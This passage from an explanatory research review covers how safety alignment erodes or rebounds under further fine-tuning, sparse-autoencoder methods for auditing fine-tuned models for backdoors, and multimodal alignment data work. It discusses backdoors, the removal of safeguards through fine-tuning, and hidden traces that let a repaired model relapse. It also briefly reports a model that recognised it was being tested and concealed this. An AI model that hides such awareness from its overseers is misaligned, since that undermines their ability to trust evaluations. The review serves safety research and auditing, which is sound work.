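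Huang and colleagues then trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets were less safe after this training, and they lost their safety faster in the second stage, even when compared from the same starting level. This also happened when the second stage used only harmless general instructions. The result supports their formula and suggests that developers can vary the refusals they train on as an easy precaution.

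Their last experiment is the hardest to explain as a return to pre-training. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the scores were close to the original ones, and then repeated the first kind of training. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. If the reversal had simply restored the original model, the length of the first stage would have made no difference, so the earlier training must have left some effect that didn't show up in the scores.

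Huang and colleagues present this as an addition to elasticity, and both explanations can be partly right. Their account doesn't explain why rebound grew with pre-training data in TinyLlama, and the compression argument doesn't explain the hidden traces. Huang and colleagues also tested only whether their models' behaviour changed as the formula predicts, and didn't measure the forces directly.

Other researchers have built on elasticity by asking which examples in later training weaken alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the model's return toward its pre-alignment behavior to "high-gradient" samples, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. If this is right, the effect of later training depends on its content as well as its amount.

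There is little evidence from large models. An earlier version of Ji and colleagues' paper includes a test on Qwen1.5-72B, which also showed elasticity, but only for the sentiment of film reviews. Huang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. Rebound grew with model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is a reason to test today's leading models. But those models are far larger and receive much more training after pre-training, so the trend can't establish how they would behave.

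### The team's conclusions about open models

Elasticity matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and train them further. Ji and nine co-authors write that open release lets outside researchers find and fix weaknesses quickly but also makes misuse easier. They warn that if methods for reversing alignment improve, removing a model's safeguards will become much easier, giving attackers an advantage over defenders.

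The team suggests making the datasets for different training goals more similar in size, so that the effects of later training don't fall mainly on the smallest. They also consider cleaning the pre-training data effective but expensive. The first suggestion follows from the theorem, but their own rebound results are evidence against just adding more of the same alignment data. The hidden traces that Huang and colleagues found also make downloaded models harder to check, because a model that someone has made harmful and then repaired can pass a test of its behaviour and still return to the harmful behaviour after only a few steps of training.

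## Work on model internals and multimodal models

Huang and colleagues' relearning experiment suggests that testing a model's answers can miss changes that earlier training has left inside it. Lou has worked on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. In his MATS project, he compared this activity before and after fine-tuning to infer what a model had learned to do. In *SAE-V*, he and three colleagues used the internal activity of multimodal models to choose better training data. Both projects rely on sparse autoencoders.

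### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one of the models in *SAE-V*). A single number is often hard to interpret because it can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a few active features out of many. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

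An SAE consists of an encoder and a dictionary. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active by multiplying the list by learned weights, adding a learned offset and setting any negative result to zero. The dictionary holds one direction for each feature. The SAE reconstructs the original list by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, and a caption about a sled dog gave (3, 4). The dictionary contains "dog" as (1, 0), "snow" as (0, 1) and "sled dog" as (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild (3, 4) from "dog" at strength 3 and "snow" at strength 4, or from "sled dog" alone at strength 5. Training favours the single feature because it minimises this loss:

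Loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description. If the activity were (3, 4.2), "sled dog" at 5 would leave a squared error of 0.04, and adding "snow" at 0.2 would remove it. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.52 with "snow" and 0.54 without it, so keeping "snow" is better. With λ at 1, the losses are 5.20 and 5.04, so dropping it is better. The description has too many features to read if λ is too low, and leaves out things that the model uses if λ is too high.

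The labels in this example are also a simplification, because a real SAE learns only directions. Researchers infer what a feature means from the text or images that activate it most, and the loss doesn't guarantee that every feature has a clear meaning.

### The MATS auditing project

Lou began his write-up of the 2024 MATS project by arguing that opening up powerful models is risky because malicious users can fine-tune them to produce toxic content or to contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. Users can do this when a model's weights are open or when a company sells fine-tuning of its closed models. While drafting, Lou heard that OpenAI had begun to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4o. These opening remarks are his most direct public statement of his own views, since his papers give the views of whole teams.

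Lou was concerned that a model with a backdoor could pass a general test and reach the public, because only a few of a huge number of fine-tuned models would be unsafe and testing every one thoroughly would cost too much. He thought the consequences could include models that spread bad values or deceive their users, and potentially AI takeovers. He also expected a model's safety to become harder to judge from its output as models became more capable.

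His alternative belongs to developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings form and change during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the field as a move away from static analysis of finished models. Lou thought earlier work had concentrated on small numbers of parameters and features, and he wanted to know how features change overall.

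In his method, an auditor chooses one set of prompts on the subject the model may have been trained on and another set of general prompts. The auditor runs both sets through the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each token, an SAE identifies the most active features in each model, and the auditor counts how many the two models share.

For example, an auditor who suspects training on medical advice might compare the top ten features in the two versions. If they share eight on general prompts but only six on medical prompts, the overlap is 25% lower for medicine, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the model most in that area. Lou calls his measure of the gap the "Intersection Difference Rate" but describes the calculation only in outline.

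Lou tested the method on small chat models from three families: Qwen (0.5B), Gemma (2B) and Mistral (7B). He fine-tuned them on specific subjects and took the general prompts from the Alpaca dataset. On every task, the overlap was lower for the subject-specific prompts, and he reported a gap of more than 15%. The gap narrowed as he included more features per token and then levelled off, so the result did not depend on using only the top few. The gap was much smaller for Qwen than for the other models. Lou wrote that this matched Qwen's evaluation results, which would make sense if Qwen had learned less from the fine-tuning.

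In the write-up, Lou said the project "proved" that features related to the fine-tuning subject change more than others. His evidence was a consistent pattern in experiments on three small models, and he offered no mathematical proof or explanation of the mechanism. He acknowledged that he had not fully tested the effects of model architecture or the amount of training data. He also called the 15% gap significant, but that figure is the size of the effect, not the result of a statistical test.

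An auditor could strengthen the evidence by also running the medical prompts on a model fine-tuned on law. If the overlap fell there too, the gap would partly reflect something about medical text, such as its specialised vocabulary, and would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

Lou listed several practical advantages of the method: the prompts stay the same for every audit, nobody has to grade the answers, and the result doesn't vary with the randomness of generated text. But the auditor still needs prompts on the right subject, and these are hard to choose when someone has hidden a backdoor. Lou's experiments used fine-tuning on known subjects, so they are better evidence that the method can confirm a suspected danger than that it can find an unknown one.

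Using one SAE for both versions of a model would also make the changes hard to interpret. Fine-tuning might slightly rotate the direction that represents a concept, and the SAE would then show the feature as weaker or missing even though the model still represents the concept. Any change is a useful warning in an audit, but to explain it, researchers would need to train a second SAE on the fine-tuned model and match the two sets of features by what activates them.

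### Align Anything

Lou's next two projects were about multimodal models. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a preference dataset covering text, images, audio and video, with prompts from 24 existing datasets and answers from 27 models. Annotators agreed less often about which answer was better when media other than text were involved, so the team added a written critique and suggestions for improvement to each answer. With this feedback, agreement rose from 62.5% to 70.5% for questions about images and from 58.7% to 64.3% for generated audio. For text alone, it rose by less than one point.

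The team then trained a model to write this kind of feedback, had the original model use it to revise its answers, and used the original and revised answers as preference pairs. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of answering questions about images, DPO with ordinary pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 90.0 to 88.2, while DPO with the new pairs raised it to 97.4. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary training, is less informative because ratios become very large when the ordinary gain is close to zero. On one video benchmark, for example, ordinary training gained 0.02 points and the new method 0.28. Ji and colleagues also released eval-anything, a set of tests for whether a model can combine information from several media and choose suitable media for its answer. No open model could yet take in and produce every medium, so they trained and tested their method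 on each combination separately.

The paper consistently gives the dataset's size as 200,000 entries, whereas *SAE-V* gives 400,000. The first figure is better supported because it comes from the paper that describes how the team built the dataset. In December 2024, PKU-Alignment's public *Align-Anything* collection listed only about 85,600 rows of preference data, plus English and Chinese instruction datasets of about 105,000 entries each. Even with the instruction data, which the Align-Anything documentation calls a "sibling project", the total is only about 296,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect the *SAE-V* experiments, which used a subset of 40,000 entries with text and images.

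### SAE-V

Researchers had mostly used SAEs on text-only models. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained them on multimodal models and used the resulting features to select data for alignment. They mainly studied LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which encodes images with a separate network, and Chameleon-7B, which turns images into tokens and processes them together with words.

The team first compared SAEs trained on text with SAE-V models trained on a mixture of text and images. On Chameleon-7B, the text-trained SAE was not sparse, activating an average of 24,758 features per token, while SAE-V activated about 50. The text-trained SAE also reconstructed Chameleon's activity less accurately than a baseline of all zeros. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, SAE-V used about twice as many features as the text-trained SAE, but its reconstructions were more accurate. SAE-V also transferred well to Mistral-7B, the text-only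 model on which LLaVA-NeXT-7B is based.

Lou and colleagues tested whether the features captured the important parts of a picture by dividing images into patches and removing those with the lowest feature scores. In a photo of a dog, almost all the remaining patches showed the dog. With a quarter of the patches left, three of their four scoring methods kept classification accuracy close to 70%, well above the accuracy with random removal.

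#### The data filter

The filter is meant to find examples in which the text and the image are closely connected. It works in three stages.

1. The team runs 1,000 examples through the multimodal model and records which text and image tokens activate each feature. An image token represents part of a picture.
2. For each feature, they take the five text tokens and five image tokens that activate it most. They pair these by rank, compare the model's internal activity for the two tokens in each pair, and average the five similarities. The average becomes the feature's weight.
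3. They score every example in the dataset by adding up the weights of its active features, then keep the examples with the highest scores.

The second stage uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the weights might be 0.8 for a "dog" feature, 0.6 for "grass" and 0.1 for a feature that responds to commas. A photo of a dog on a lawn, with a question about what the dog is doing, might activate all three and score 1.5. An example that activated only the comma feature would score 0.1, and the filter would probably remove it.

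The score is a sum, so an example can also rank highly by activating many features with modest weights. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing longer or more detailed examples. Consistent with this, a simpler filter that only counted active features also generally beat random selection.

#### Results

The team trained models with DPO on the selected data and tested them on LLaVA-Bench. The paper gives its best results as percentages of the scores from training on the full dataset, but doesn't state those full-data scores in the text. Dividing each result by its percentage gives the figures in the last column.

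| Model | Dataset | Filter | Data used | Score | Stated share of full-data score | Implied full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Align Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Align Anything | Similarity | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | Align Anything | Similarity | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon-7B | RLAIF-V | Similarity | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

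The co-occurrence filter, which counts only features active on both a text token and an image token, produced the highest LLaVA-NeXT score. The similarity filter, the paper's main method, was more consistent and beat random selection at every amount of data.

The first two rows should imply the same full-data score but don't, and the difference is too large to be explained by rounding. Depending on which baseline is right, the gain was 12–15% with half the data and 8–11% with a fifth. The Chameleon rows use different datasets but imply almost exactly the same full-data score. This may be a coincidence, or the team may have compared both results with one baseline, in which case the 125% would not be a comparison with the full RLAIF-V dataset.

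All four scores are also the best results from tests of several filters and amounts of data, so they probably overstate what someone would gain by choosing a filter and an amount in advance. The similarity filter's consistent lead over random selection on LLaVA-NeXT is better evidence that the filter works. With Chameleon and the Align Anything data, the filters made little difference when the team used a small share of the examples, and the gains were clearest when it used 50–70%.

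Lou and colleagues also calculated the average feature weight inside the trained models and found that it correlated with the models' benchmark scores at 0.84. Models that represented related text and images more similarly tended to perform better. But these models all came from the same filtering experiment, so better data could have improved both measures without one causing the other. The team acknowledges that it lacks a full theory of how the two measures are related.

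They compared their filter with IFD (instruction-following difficulty), an existing method they adapted to multimodal data. IFD reached a slightly higher peak, but it requires training an additional model to score the data. SAE-V also requires training an SAE, which took 30,000 steps on eight GPUs. It therefore saves the most computation relative to IFD when a suitable SAE already exists or when developers can use the same one to filter several datasets.

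### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

The SAE-V filter is based on the idea that the most useful features connect text with images. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that features specific to one medium are also useful. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found some features that responded mainly to visual patterns and others mainly to emotional language. Removing the image-specific features reduced accuracy on an image task from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 75.7%. The difference is small, but it raises the possibility that the SAE-V filter discards good examples about texture or tone. They also found that an SAE made CLIP's features more coherent, which supports the use of SAEs on multimodal models.

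Researchers at leading AI companies have become more doubtful that readable features are enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to methods they can test on practical problems. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalled trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" of reconstruction without knowing whether SAEs were useful, and said he had learned little in the first half of that year.

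By this standard, the experiment in *SAE-V* is well designed, because it tests whether the features improve a trained model and compares them with a method that doesn't use SAEs. The other method did about as well, which is less encouraging for SAEs.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components, with the long-term aim of understanding them fully. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss warning signs. The team also needs to investigate real incidents, which often means finding out what was happening inside a model when it acted.

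*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, including Lou's MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger) describes a newer tool for the kind of audit that Lou attempted. The method trains one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Researchers can read these descriptions directly, whereas they must interpret the list of features that an SAE gives, but the training doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are accurate.

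Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents use the method to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. They could look for the problem without knowing what it was, whereas an auditor using Lou's method has to guess the subject of the fine-tuning in advance.

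The main reason for using SAEs has also been challenged. Researchers adopted them largely because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable on their own. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% had one main role and 2–4% remained unexplained. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work convincing enough to expect some of it to transfer, but points out that outsiders can't check this on commercial models whose designs are secret. If it does transfer, an auditor could compare a model's own neurons before and after fine-tuning, without training an SAE first.
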